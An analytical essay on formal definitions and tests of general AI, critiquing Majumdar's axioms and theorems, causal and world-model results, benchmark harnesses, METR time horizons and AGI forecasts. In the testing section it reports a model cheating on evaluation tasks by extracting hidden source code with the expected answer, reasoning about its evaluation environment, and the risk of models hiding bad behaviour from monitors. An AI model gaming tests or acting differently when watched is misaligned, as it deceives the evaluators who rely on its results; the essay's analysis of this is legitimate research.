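No program can be a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues show that some reflective oracle is limit computable. Their method answers the first few questions roughly, checks that the answers are consistent with one another, then adds more questions and more precision, backtracking when it can't extend its answers consistently. They also show that agents that use Thompson sampling over this set approach an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than a small amount by changing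 only its own strategy. This holds even if the agents don't know the rules of the game at the start, provided the game is computable.

The original problem, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993, concerned players who know the game and simply choose the best reply to their beliefs. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues write that the 2016 paper did not fully formulate or prove a solution to that problem, and they supply one. Leike and Taylor co-wrote both papers, so they are partly correcting their own work. The 2025 paper also uses the oracle to build an agent that holds consistent beliefs about its own future actions.

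These results fix the problem with the agent's beliefs about other agents, as long as all the agents use the same oracle, but they don't make the agent fully part of the world. In all these models, an agent is a fixed rule that receives observations and sends out actions, and nothing in the environment can change the rule. The environment can stop giving rewards or responding to the agent's actions, but it can't damage the agent's memory or slow its computation. A robot's computer is inside the world that the robot acts on, so a proof about one of these agents doesn't automatically apply to the robot.

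### Feasible resources

Even a program that eventually succeeds may take far too long. For example, a lock might open after the right sequence of 100 presses on two buttons and allow any number of attempts. An asymptotically optimal agent will open it if the prize is large enough, but at a billion codes per second, the search would take about 20 trillion years on average. The general theorems on asymptotic optimality give no rate of learning, and Leike, Lattimore and colleagues think that guarantees for a finite time are probably impossible without further assumptions.

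Planning can be hard even when the agent already knows how its environment works. If the environment has finitely many states and the agent can always see which one it is in, planning is feasible. Leike and Hutter note that if part of the state is hidden, deciding whether some plan achieves a given expected score is PSPACE-complete. No known algorithm solves all such problems in polynomial time.

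Iris van Rooij and colleagues argued in their 2024 paper *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable too. In their learning problem, the learner receives examples of situations and how people behave in them. It has to find a program, within a length limit, that behaves acceptably more often than random choice would.

Van Rooij and colleagues compare building human-like AI by learning from data with a problem that computer scientists already know to be hard. In that problem, either a short program fits a source of examples perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance, and the task is to determine which is true. A fast learner would make this easy, because we could run it and test the resulting program on new examples. If the program beat chance, a perfect one would have to exist. A fast learner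 would therefore give a fast method for NP, a huge class of problems for which most computer scientists think no such method exists. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that nobody can feasibly build human-like AI by learning from data.

Michael Guerzhoy replied, also in 2024, that the proof allows the examples to come from any source, while human behaviour is a particular source with its own structure. Showing that this source is among the hard ones would require a precise definition of "human-like", which the proof doesn't give.

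I think this reply succeeds. The proof uses no facts about people, so the same reasoning would apply to learning to identify spam, yet programs do this every day. If the usual assumption about NP is right, no fast method can learn from every possible source, but one may still work for the sources we care about.

The part of the argument that still holds matters because it applies even when a short program fits the data perfectly. For example, good encryption can use a short program and a short key to turn a simple message into apparent noise. A simple pattern can therefore be too hard to find. So although the no-free-lunch theorems leave open the possibility that learning is feasible in a simple world, anyone who claims that a general agent is feasible has to assume more about its tasks than simplicity.

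## How far generality survives a change of tasks

Majumdar argues that even an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can end an agent's generality. His argument uses the agent's failure set, which contains every task on which it scores below the pass mark. Suppose a cook meets all nine of Majumdar's axioms for a restaurant's usual mix of services, but next year there will be more weddings and fewer quiet lunches. If the cook can handle lunches and dinners but not weddings, the failure set contains only weddings.

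He measures the size of a change by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of tasks. Suppose the mix changes from 60 percent lunches, 30 percent dinners and 10 percent weddings to 55, 30 and 15 percent. Weddings gain 5 percentage points, lunches lose 5, and no combination of services changes by more, so the distance is 0.05. For a finite family of tasks, the distance is the total weight that moves between tasks.

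### Adding weight to a failed task

In Lemma 6.1, Majumdar takes any task that the agent fails and mixes a share η of it into the task distribution μ. The new distribution is

μ′ = (1 − η)μ + ην,

where ν puts all its weight on the failed task. No set of tasks gains or loses more than η, so the distance between μ and μ′ is at most η. The failure set now has a weight of at least η, even if it had none before.

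Theorem 6.2 applies this to the breadth axiom, which allows the agent to fail with probability at most δ. If η is larger than δ, the agent fails too often under μ′ and no longer satisfies the axiom. For example, if δ is 5 percent, the cook no longer satisfies it when weddings make up 6 percent of the tasks.

The proof is correct up to this point, but Majumdar also claims, in the theorem and the abstract, that "arbitrarily small" shifts can destroy the property. His proof needs a shift larger than δ, so when δ is 5 percent, it doesn't cover a shift of 1 percentage point.

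Whether a small shift can break breadth depends on the agent's slack, which is the permitted probability of failure minus the actual one. A shift of 3 percentage points in total variation distance changes the probability of any set of tasks, including the set the agent fails, by at most 3 points. Breadth therefore survives every shift up to the slack. If the agent fails any tasks, a shift slightly larger than the slack can break breadth by moving probability from tasks the agent passes to tasks it fails.

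If an agent fails 2 percent of the time and the definition allows 5 percent, its breadth survives any shift in tasks of up to 3 percentage points. Majumdar's theorem shows a danger only above 5 points, because his proof counts the added failures but not the original 2 percent. He therefore overstates the danger of tiny shifts and misses some of the danger of moderate ones.

The agent with ten equally likely tasks, which showed that the nine axioms are consistent, has no slack because it fails one task in ten and the example permits only 10 percent failure. Raising the weight of the failed task from 10 to 10.1 percent breaks breadth, so Majumdar's "arbitrarily small" is right for this agent. Permitting 20 percent failure would give it 10 percentage points of slack. The other axioms would also hold throughout that range, as long as practice still left the agent with the same scores.

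Slack can never exceed δ, the permitted probability of failure, so even an agent that fails one task in a billion can lose breadth under a shift slightly larger than δ. Majumdar is right that increasing scale does not remove this sensitivity as long as some failure remains, but a larger model can be less sensitive. If the limit is 5 percent and a larger model fails 1 percent of the time instead of 4 percent, slack grows from 1 percentage point to 4. Anyone who relies on this slack has to know the actual probability of failure, which testers can only estimate.

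In an appendix, Majumdar applies his theorem to systems that follow written instructions. He writes that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of instructions can concentrate weight on those the system handles badly. But a change of 1 point can add at most 1 point of weight to them, which is a problem only for a system already at its limit.

### Other axioms

The limit on constraint violations has slack that works the same way. If an agent may violate constraints on 3 percent of tasks and does so on 1 percent, it stays within the limit after any shift of up to 2 percentage points.

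Calibration has no such protection, because the tasks on which an agent states a given confidence may be very rare. Suppose a cook would claim to be 99 percent sure of success only for state banquets, which currently have no weight, and would fail at every one. As soon as banquets get any weight, the success rate at that confidence level is 0, and the calibration axiom fails. So an arbitrarily small shift can make some agents lose the label "AGI" even if they exceed the breadth requirement by a wide margin. Majumdar's broader claim is true of these agents, but his proof doesn't establish it.

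An agent keeps breadth under every possible distribution only if it passes every task in the family, because a distribution can put all its weight on a single task. For the same reason, the agent's worst average over all distributions equals its lowest score on any task.

### Changing the tasks themselves

The robustness axiom covers changes to the tasks rather than to their weights. It allows each change to harm at most a share δ of the tasks, where "harm" means lowering the score by more than ε. Majumdar's Theorem 6.5 states that the axiom fails if any permitted change harms a set of tasks with positive weight. Suppose new cupboards harm the cook's work at 3 percent of services, and δ is 5 percent. The axiom then holds, although the theorem implies that it fails.

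The last line of the proof mistakenly uses the inequality 1 ≤ 1 − δ, which is true only when δ is 0. The proof therefore works only if the definer permits no harmed tasks. The correct condition is that the harmed tasks weigh more than δ, but with this correction the theorem just restates when the axiom fails.

Some agents are robust to every possible change of tasks, although Majumdar calls the theorem "Impossibility of Universal Robustness". One possible change turns every task into the agent's worst task. To withstand it, the agent must score within ε of its lowest score on all but a share δ of the tasks, and an agent that does so withstands every other change too. An agent can meet this condition with low scores if they are even. One that scores 0 on both coding and planning meets it, as does one that scores 0.6 on both. An agent that scores 0.9 on coding and 0.3 on planning fails it unless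 the definer permits large or frequent drops.

### Average scores and new data

Because breadth is a yes-or-no condition, a tiny change in performance can change whether an agent meets it. If the limit is a 5 percent failure rate, an agent whose rate rises from 5 to 5.1 percent loses breadth, though its users would hardly notice the difference.

Moving one percentage point of weight from a task with a score of 1 to a task with a score of 0 lowers the average score by 0.01, and no other move of that size lowers it more. The average therefore changes by no more than the total variation distance between the old and new task weights. If the weight on planning rises from 20 to 30 percent, the agent with 0.9 on coding and 0.3 on planning sees its average fall from 0.78 to 0.72, a drop of 0.06 for a distance of 0.10.

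The tool-use axiom compares an agent's average with tools to its average without them. Each average can move by the full distance, so the gain from tools can change by up to twice the distance. If tools add 0.20 to an agent's average and the axiom requires a gain of at least 0.10, the axiom still holds after any shift of up to 0.05.

These guarantees are useless when every new task differs slightly from the old ones. Suppose every route for a delivery robot becomes 3 kilometres longer, and none of the new lengths matches an old one. The total variation distance is then 1, its maximum, even though the robot may do almost as well as before. If each extra kilometre lowers its score by at most 0.02, its average score can fall by at most 0.06. Majumdar mentions the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart the old and new tasks are, but none of his theorems uses it.

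Researchers in machine learning have a similar problem when they train a system on one kind of data and use it on another. Majumdar cites *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), in which Shai Ben-David and colleagues bound the error on the new data. For any prediction rule in a given set of candidates,

error on new data ≤ error on old data + D + λ.

D is the most that any two candidates' rate of disagreement differs between the old data and the new. λ is the smallest sum of a single candidate's error on the old data and its error on the new data.

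The proof compares the chosen rule with the candidate that has the smallest total error on the old and new data. On the old data, the two rules disagree at most as often as the sum of their error rates there. On the new data, they disagree at most D more often than that. Adding the candidate's error rate on the new data gives the bound on the chosen rule's error there.

For example, a spam filter might misclassify 4 percent of the messages in one office. If D is 3 percent and λ is 2 percent, it misclassifies at most 9 percent in another office. D can be small even when the total variation distance is 1, because it doesn't count differences the candidates can't detect, such as a new typeface if they use only the words. But λ is large when no single rule works in both offices, perhaps because messages about prize draws are spam in one and ordinary business in the other. We can estimate D from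 unsorted messages, but somebody has to sort messages from the new office to check λ.

### Causal models

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that does well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. Such a model describes which variables influence which others, and with what probabilities. With a causal model, an agent can tell that pushing a barometer's needle down by hand won't make it rain, even though a falling barometer often comes before rain.

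They measure success by regret, which is how far the agent's expected score falls short of the best possible score in the changed environment. An agent can therefore have low regret despite a low score if no agent could do well there. Majumdar instead uses a fixed pass mark, so his argument from failure sets does not rule out an agent with low regret under every change.

The theorem has four main assumptions:

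- The agent makes one decision, which does not affect the parts of the environment that determine its score. Carrying an umbrella meets this condition, but steering a car does not.
- The best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment, so no single decision is best in all circumstances.
- Whoever recovers the causal model already knows the scoring rule.
- The agent has low regret under every "local" change and every random mixture of such changes. A local change sets or transforms a variable without regard to the others, such as holding the air pressure low.

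The agent also knows which change has occurred. Richens and Everitt point out that this makes its job easier, so it would need at least the same knowledge if it didn't know.

To see how the agent's decisions reveal the model, suppose it scores 0.6 if it takes an umbrella, whatever the weather. Without one, it scores 1 on a dry day and 0 on a wet day. We want to know p, the probability of rain when someone holds the air pressure low. We tell the agent that someone will hold the pressure low with probability q, and that otherwise the day will be dry. Its expected score without an umbrella is then 1 − qp, so it should take one when this falls below 0.6.

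We can raise q gradually and note when the agent changes its decision. If an agent with no regret switches at q = 0.5, then 0.5p = 0.4, so p = 0.8. A similar test with high pressure might give 0.2, and the difference would show that air pressure influences rain. If we instead set the barometer needle by hand, an agent with no regret will make the same decision wherever we set it.

An agent with some regret may switch a little too early or too late. If its regret is at most 0.02, it could switch anywhere between q = 0.475 and q = 0.525, and our estimate of p would be between 0.76 and 0.84. Richens and Everitt prove that when regret is small, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to it. The recovered model may also leave out weak causal links. The theorem holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are those where the probabilities balance so exactly that a variable never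 affects the expected score.

They also prove the converse for a causal model that includes all common causes. An agent with an approximate model of this kind can find low-regret decisions, and when the model's errors are small, the regret they add is proportional to their size. An agent that has such a model and knows what has changed can therefore be widely robust.

The causal model is hard to obtain from observation alone. A record of barometer readings and rainfall shows that they go together, but without further assumptions the same record could come from a world in which barometers cause rain. That record alone, however long, isn't enough to train an agent to cope with every change. This seems a more serious obstacle to robustness than the small shifts in Majumdar's theorem, because more training on the same kind of data doesn't remove it.

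Agents that cope with fewer kinds of change may need to know less. Richens and Everitt expect that one could still recover part of the causal model from such agents. They also expect the result to extend to decisions that affect the environment, but their theorems do not cover such decisions.

### World models

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that stays in one environment and receives new goals. Here, a world model gives the probability of each next state of the environment after each possible action. The paper proves that anyone who can see how the agent would act on enough different goals can recover an approximate world model.

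The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and its probabilities never change. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. It always acts the same way given the same history and goal. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − r times the best possible chance.

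Suppose each pull of a lever opens a hatch with an unknown probability p. We ask a robot to press either a red or a blue button and then pull the lever 100 times. If it presses red, it succeeds if the hatch opens at most k times. If it presses blue, it succeeds if the hatch opens more than k times. Its choice of button shows which result it treats as more likely. As we raise k from 0 to 100, a perfect agent switches from blue to red at about 100p, so a switch at 80 suggests that p is about 0.8.

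For an imperfect agent, the error in the estimate p̂ satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p)/((n − 1)(1 − r))).

The 100 pulls make a goal of depth 201, because each pull counts as two sub-goals and the button as one. If p is 0.8 and the agent achieves at least 90 percent of the best possible chance of success, the error is at most 0.042. If the agent achieves only 10 percent of the best chance, but on goals of depth 2,001, the error is at most 0.04. Even a poor agent must therefore contain an accurate model if it meets such a guarantee on very long goals.

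Agents that pursue only immediate results do not need a world model. An agent choosing between two levers for its next pull only needs to know which is more likely to work, not how often each one does. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is perfect, we may not be able to infer any useful bounds on the probabilities from its choices.

An experiment tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's condition. The models recovered from them still had a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals the agents had learned to handle. This suggests the method may also work for agents that are usually competent but sometimes fail badly, though the environment was tiny.

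The theorem is less surprising than the paper's title suggests. The goals in the proof are close to direct questions about probabilities, so an agent that handles them well must encode the answers in some form. The theorem also applies to any fixed policy, including a huge table that lists an action for every history and goal. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem assumes a competent agent, so it does not show that one exists. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) considers environments that the agent can only partly observe, which the 2025 theorem does not cover.

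An agent needs less knowledge to cope with new goals than to cope with a changed environment. Richens and colleagues show this with two variables that change at the same time, such as a barometer reading and the weather. An agent can plan perfectly for any goal if it knows how likely each combination of values is after each action, even if it doesn't know which variable influences the other. It needs to know which influences which only when somebody intervenes, for example by turning the barometer's needle by hand. An agent could therefore perform optimally on every goal in its present environment and still fail after a change to one variable.

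## What testing from outside can show

A tester who cannot look inside an agent can still give it tasks and count how many it fails. Majumdar claims in Theorem 6.6 that no finite number of tasks can settle, for every possible task distribution, whether an agent is an AGI. The theorem is nearly right about borderline agents, but its proof is wrong. For other agents, a few dozen tasks can be enough.

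### Telling two distributions apart

In the theorem, the tester sees n tasks drawn independently from a distribution μ, together with everything the agent does on them, and answers "yes" or "no". The tester doesn't know μ. Majumdar claims that whatever rule the tester follows, there are two distributions μ₀ and μ₁ such that the agent is an AGI under μ₀ but not under μ₁, and

P(yes under μ₀) + P(no under μ₁) ≤ 1.

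Both terms are probabilities of a correct answer. If they add up to at most 1, the tester does no better than a coin toss in at least one of the two cases.

Majumdar's μ₀ contains only tasks that the agent passes. To get μ₁, he mixes in a share ε of one task that it fails, with ε larger than the permitted probability of failure. Suppose the definition permits 5 percent and ε is 10 percent. A tester who sees 59 tasks and says "yes" if the agent passes them all, and "no" otherwise, is always right under μ₀. Under μ₁, the agent passes all 59 with probability 0.9⁵⁹, or about 0.002, so the tester is right with probability 0.998. The tester's two probabilities of being right add up to 1.998, nearly twice what the theorem allows. The sum stays above 1.95 for any ε above 5 percent.

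The mistake is in one line of the proof. With probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, the failed task never turns up under μ₁, and the tester then sees just what μ₀ would have produced. It follows that

P(no under μ₁) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ · P(yes under μ₀).

Majumdar instead writes P(no under μ₀) at the end and calls the result a "trivial bound". For a tester who always says "no", both probabilities of "no" are 1, and his bound becomes 1 ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is false. The correct inequality only limits the sum to at most 2 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is 1.998 in the example.

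The theorem also assumes too little about the agent. It requires only that the agent fails some task, and an agent that fails every task meets that condition. Such an agent is not an AGI under any distribution, so a tester who always says "no" is always right about it. Majumdar also checks only the breadth axiom under μ₀, although the theorem is about all nine axioms.

A different pair of distributions gives most of the same conclusion for breadth. Suppose the agent fails exactly 5 percent of the time under one distribution and 5.0001 percent under the other, where 5 percent is the highest rate allowed. For any fixed number of tasks, we can choose two such distributions so close together that each of the tester's possible answers has almost the same probability under both. The correct answer differs between the two distributions, so the probabilities of answering correctly add up to barely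 more than 1. No finite test can therefore guarantee an error rate clearly below one half for every distribution.

Testing whether a failure rate is just above or just below a limit is hard for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Speed cameras have the same problem with cars barely over the speed limit. Telling a failure rate of 4 percent from one of 6 percent, with at most a 5 percent chance of error either way, takes about 1,300 tasks. Telling 4.9 percent from 5.1 percent takes about 130,000, because a gap ten times smaller needs a hundred times as many tasks.

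### Counting failures

Testers can avoid the borderline cases by leaving a margin. They state the task distribution, the pass mark, the budget and the failure rate they want to rule out, then draw tasks independently and count failures. If the agent passes all n tasks and (1 − p)ⁿ is at most 0.05, they can rule out failure rates of p or more with 95 percent confidence.

| Claim about the failure rate | Tasks needed, with no failures |
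|---|---|
| Below 5 percent | 59 |
| Below 1 percent | 299 |
| Below 0.1 percent | 2,995 |

"95 percent confidence" means that an agent with a failure rate of 5 percent or more would pass all 59 tasks less than one time in twenty. It is not the probability that an agent which passes has a failure rate below 5 percent. If a company submits twenty versions, each with a failure rate of 5 percent, it can expect about one of them to pass.

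Good agents can also fail the test. An agent that fails only 1 percent of the time has a 55 percent chance of completing 59 tasks without a failure. Testers can allow one failure in 93 tasks, or two in 124, at the same level of confidence, but they have to choose beforehand. If they plan for 59 tasks, see one failure and only then extend the test to 93, an agent with a 5 percent failure rate has a 7.5 percent chance of passing instead of 5 percent.

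Breadth also complicates testing because it depends on the agent's expected score on each task, which testers can't determine from a single attempt. If the pass mark is 0.7, an agent with an 80 percent chance of success on every task passes them all, even though it fails one attempt in five on average. Testers therefore have to repeat each task several times to estimate breadth. If they just count successful attempts, they measure the average score instead.

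Majumdar concludes from Theorem 6.6 that no finite procedure can decide whether an agent is an AGI "without restricting the admissible class of task distributions". Testers who choose the tasks can make such a restriction by naming one distribution. They still don't know which tasks the agent fails, so borderline agents remain hard to judge, but the table above applies to other agents.

### When the count misleads

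The arithmetic requires tasks drawn independently from the distribution in the claim. Sixty tasks made up of ten versions each of six puzzles may provide little more evidence than six tasks. If an agent fails 5 percent of puzzles and gets the versions of each puzzle either all right or all wrong, it has a 74 percent chance of passing all sixty tasks.

Benchmark designers also tend to prefer tasks that a program can mark. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, added more open-ended tasks to its tests in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. A benchmark of only coding problems would have missed both weaknesses.

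Even within one company's research, the average success rate depends heavily on the mix of tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that coding agents working on their own succeeded at 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35 percent in launching them, and 25 percent in writing the software that runs finished models. If monitoring made up 80 percent of a sample and the other two kinds 10 percent each, the average would be 69 percent. If writing that software made up 80 percent instead, the average would be 31 percent.

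Tasks that the agent saw in training cause a different error. Suppose an agent fails one new task in five but has memorised the answers to 90 percent of the test. It then fails only 2 percent of the test tasks and has a 30 percent chance of passing 59 in a row. If all 59 tasks were new, its chance would be about two in a million. Testers can prevent this error by writing tasks after training has finished and keeping them secret.

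A test result can also go out of date as the mix of tasks changes. Majumdar treats the distribution at each moment as a separate index and says that no distribution-independent guarantee holds across them. But the result can still hold if the change is limited. If 299 tasks without a failure support a failure rate below 1 percent, and the definition permits 5 percent, the mix can shift by 4 percentage points and the agent will still count as broad.

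More tasks do not help if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, because testers still see only its test behaviour. METR (2026) observed that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, reasoned a good deal about its evaluation environment. METR worries that later models may learn to hide bad behaviour from monitors, and thinks that ruling this out requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which outside testers normally lack. Tasks drawn unannounced from real use would help, as long as the agent couldn't tell which ones the testers were scoring.

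### One model, several results

GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7 and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, on the same day, came from two harnesses, but the amount of reasoning that ARC Prize allowed also differed. The lower score came from the "max" setting and the higher one from "high". These are four of the six settings:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
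| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With a pass mark of 90 percent, Astra passes in every row under one harness and in none under the other. According to ARC Prize, the standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the other measures what a model can do with the features its maker designed for managing long conversations. Someone deciding whether to buy access to Astra might reasonably care more about the second.

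Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of 99.9 percent for Astra with 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7 percent on that harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much the harness affected Sol's results. With the two settings on, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

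The scoring rule can matter as much as the harness. METR's best-known measure is the 50 percent time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with such attempts:

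| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

If a definition of AGI required a horizon of 40 hours, a working week, Sol would fall short on the first estimate and qualify on the other two. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success measures what the model can get done by any means, which doesn't help someone who wants working software. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so the remaining tasks were no longer a fair sample.

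Statistical choices add to the uncertainty. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems from 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

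Horizons on real work may also be much shorter than on METR's tasks. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46 percent of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their horizon on that work was therefore probably below four hours, while METR's lowest estimate for Sol, four months earlier, was 11.3 hours. The comparison is rough because the tasks, methods and probably the models differ. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such gaps are growing because benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks over messy ones. If he is right, extending METR's trend forecasts success on tasks like METR's but is a much weaker guide to success on a research laboratory's work.

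### Whether present systems already qualify

Astra was the basis for Greg Brockman's view that AGI had arrived. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) had published a more careful argument in February, well before Astra's release, in the *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They conclude that we already have generally intelligent artificial systems "by reasonable standards" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They begin with Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test whether a machine can pass as human in conversation, and think that machines now can. They also complain that sceptics respond to each success by predicting failure at something slightly harder.

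Chen and colleagues assume that humans are generally intelligent and set aside the view that nobody is. This assumption sets a standard for "human-level", which answers Majumdar's complaint about the term. It can be consistent with the low total that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, because full marks on the Hendrycks scale require more than most people can do.

Their complaint about sceptics is fair against anyone who said in advance that passing a particular test would prove AGI and then rejected the result. It does not apply to ARC Prize, which said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. ARC Prize has maintained that position since Astra's results, although Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels. Its reason is that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, which much of the real world lacks.

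One reply to Chen and colleagues objects to comparing humans and language models by their outputs, as if both were black boxes. The critic argues that human intelligence is the natural phenomenon from which we get the concept, whereas engineers designed language models and know their operating principles. This difference doesn't matter on a definition like Majumdar's, which considers only an agent's behaviour, but it may affect what a test result is evidence for. We know from long experience what else people can usually do if they can hold an intelligent conversation. A machine may have a very different mix of abilities, so we may learn less from the same performance about how it would do on tasks that nobody tested.

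Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, argue that a lone person is the wrong comparison because human intelligence is social, embodied and collective. Their objection is partly about which resources the person is allowed to use. A doctor who can consult colleagues and examine the patient will do better than the same doctor answering written questions alone, so a model could beat the doctor working alone but lose to the doctor who has those resources.

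AGI Society checked Astra against many proposed tests and found that nobody had tried it on some of them. The available results ranged from 41.4 percent on AutomationBench to 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems. It also warned against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. OpenAI's proposed solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow came from a more capable internal model, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it.

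Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed a test of ten very different tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Because they did not draw the tasks at random, the test depends on the judgement that no narrow system could do eight such different things. That judgement may be right, but the number of successes can't establish it. Even if the tasks were a random sample, ten would be far too few, since two failures in ten are compatible with a failure rate of about 50 percent.

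### Dates for AGI

Majumdar calls AGI forecasts without an index category errors because there is no single event for them to predict. Better models and more data change the agent and perhaps the budget, but in Majumdar's account, whether the agent counts as AGI always depends on the task distribution.

This objection doesn't apply to forecasts that supply the index. In July 2026, the median dates for "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system" on Metaculus, a site that combines many people's predictions, were about four years apart. Both dates can be sensible because the two questions have different conditions. "Category error" also seems too strong for forecasts that omit the index. The question "When will the baby be tall?" doesn't specify a height, but anyone can supply one, and for every height the answer is either a date or "never".

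A change in someone's AGI forecast is hard to interpret if they don't define AGI. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that Demis Hassabis said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, then moved his estimate to 2028 or 2029 in 2026. He now expects faster progress if he meant the same thing both times, but we can infer less about progress from the new date if he adopted an easier standard. Brockman believes AGI was created around September 2026, and he and Hassabis may disagree about the technology or only about what the term means.

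Some forecasters avoid the term "AGI". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi notes that people discussing timelines often mean different milestones. His November 2026 forecasts are about systems that can fully automate AI research, and he puts the chance of one in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. To check such a forecast, someone would still have to decide which research tasks count and how much human help is compatible with "fully".

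## Whether a program can decide generality from an agent's code

Testers who have an agent's code can run copies of it on any task they like, or study the code to work out what the agent will do. A certifier is a program that reads an agent's code and reports whether the agent has a given property. Majumdar claims in Theorem 7.1 that no certifier can be right about generality for every agent. His argument uses Rice's theorem, which is usually proved from the undecidability of the halting problem.

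### Halting and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is the question of whether a program will ever finish, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that it is undecidable. Suppose some program H could always answer it from a program's text. We could then write a program D that runs H on D's own text, loops forever if H predicts that D will finish, and stops if H predicts that it won't. Either way, H is wrong about D, so no such H can exist. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares H to a library catalogue that states whether each book will have a sequel, which must be wrong about any author who looks up the entry and then does the opposite.

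Rice's theorem, from 1951, extends this result to almost every question about what programs do. It concerns semantic properties, which depend only on a program's behaviour. "Adds 1 to every number it receives" is a semantic property, but "has fewer than 100 lines" is not. If some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every program it is given, whether that program has the property.

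*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses the example of adding 1. Suppose a certifier could determine whether any given program adds 1. To find out whether some program M finishes, we could write a new program that takes a number n, runs M, and then returns n + 1. If M finishes, the new program adds 1 to every number. If M runs forever, it never returns anything. The certifier's answer would therefore reveal whether M finishes. No program can determine that for every M, so no such certifier exists.

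For any other semantic property, we replace n + 1 with a function that has the property, assuming that a program that never returns anything lacks it. If such a program has the property, we instead use a function that lacks it and reverse the certifier's answer.

*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) cautions that the theorem does not imply that the question is unanswerable for a particular function. For example, the one-line program "return n + 1" clearly adds 1.

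### Agents with a budget

Theorem 7.1 fixes the tasks, their weights, the scoring and the budget. The certifier receives the code of any "admissible" agent, one that stays within the budget, and must always correctly decide whether it is an AGI. Majumdar argues that being an AGI depends only on an agent's behaviour, and assumes that some admissible agents are AGIs and others are not. He then applies Rice's theorem.

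But Rice's theorem covers all programs, including those that never finish, and its proof relies on them. Suppose the budget is a million steps, and we build an agent that first runs M and then does its tasks well. If M takes a billion steps, the agent exceeds the budget, so the certifier never has to judge it. If we add a timer to keep the agent within the budget, the agent's behaviour depends only on whether M finishes in the time allowed, which a certifier can find out by running M for that long.

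In an appendix, Majumdar claims more generally that every semantic property that some admissible agents have and others lack is undecidable. This is false even for a single task. Suppose the agent has to answer yes or no within 1,000 steps. "Answers yes" is a semantic property, and a certifier can decide it by running the agent for 1,000 steps.

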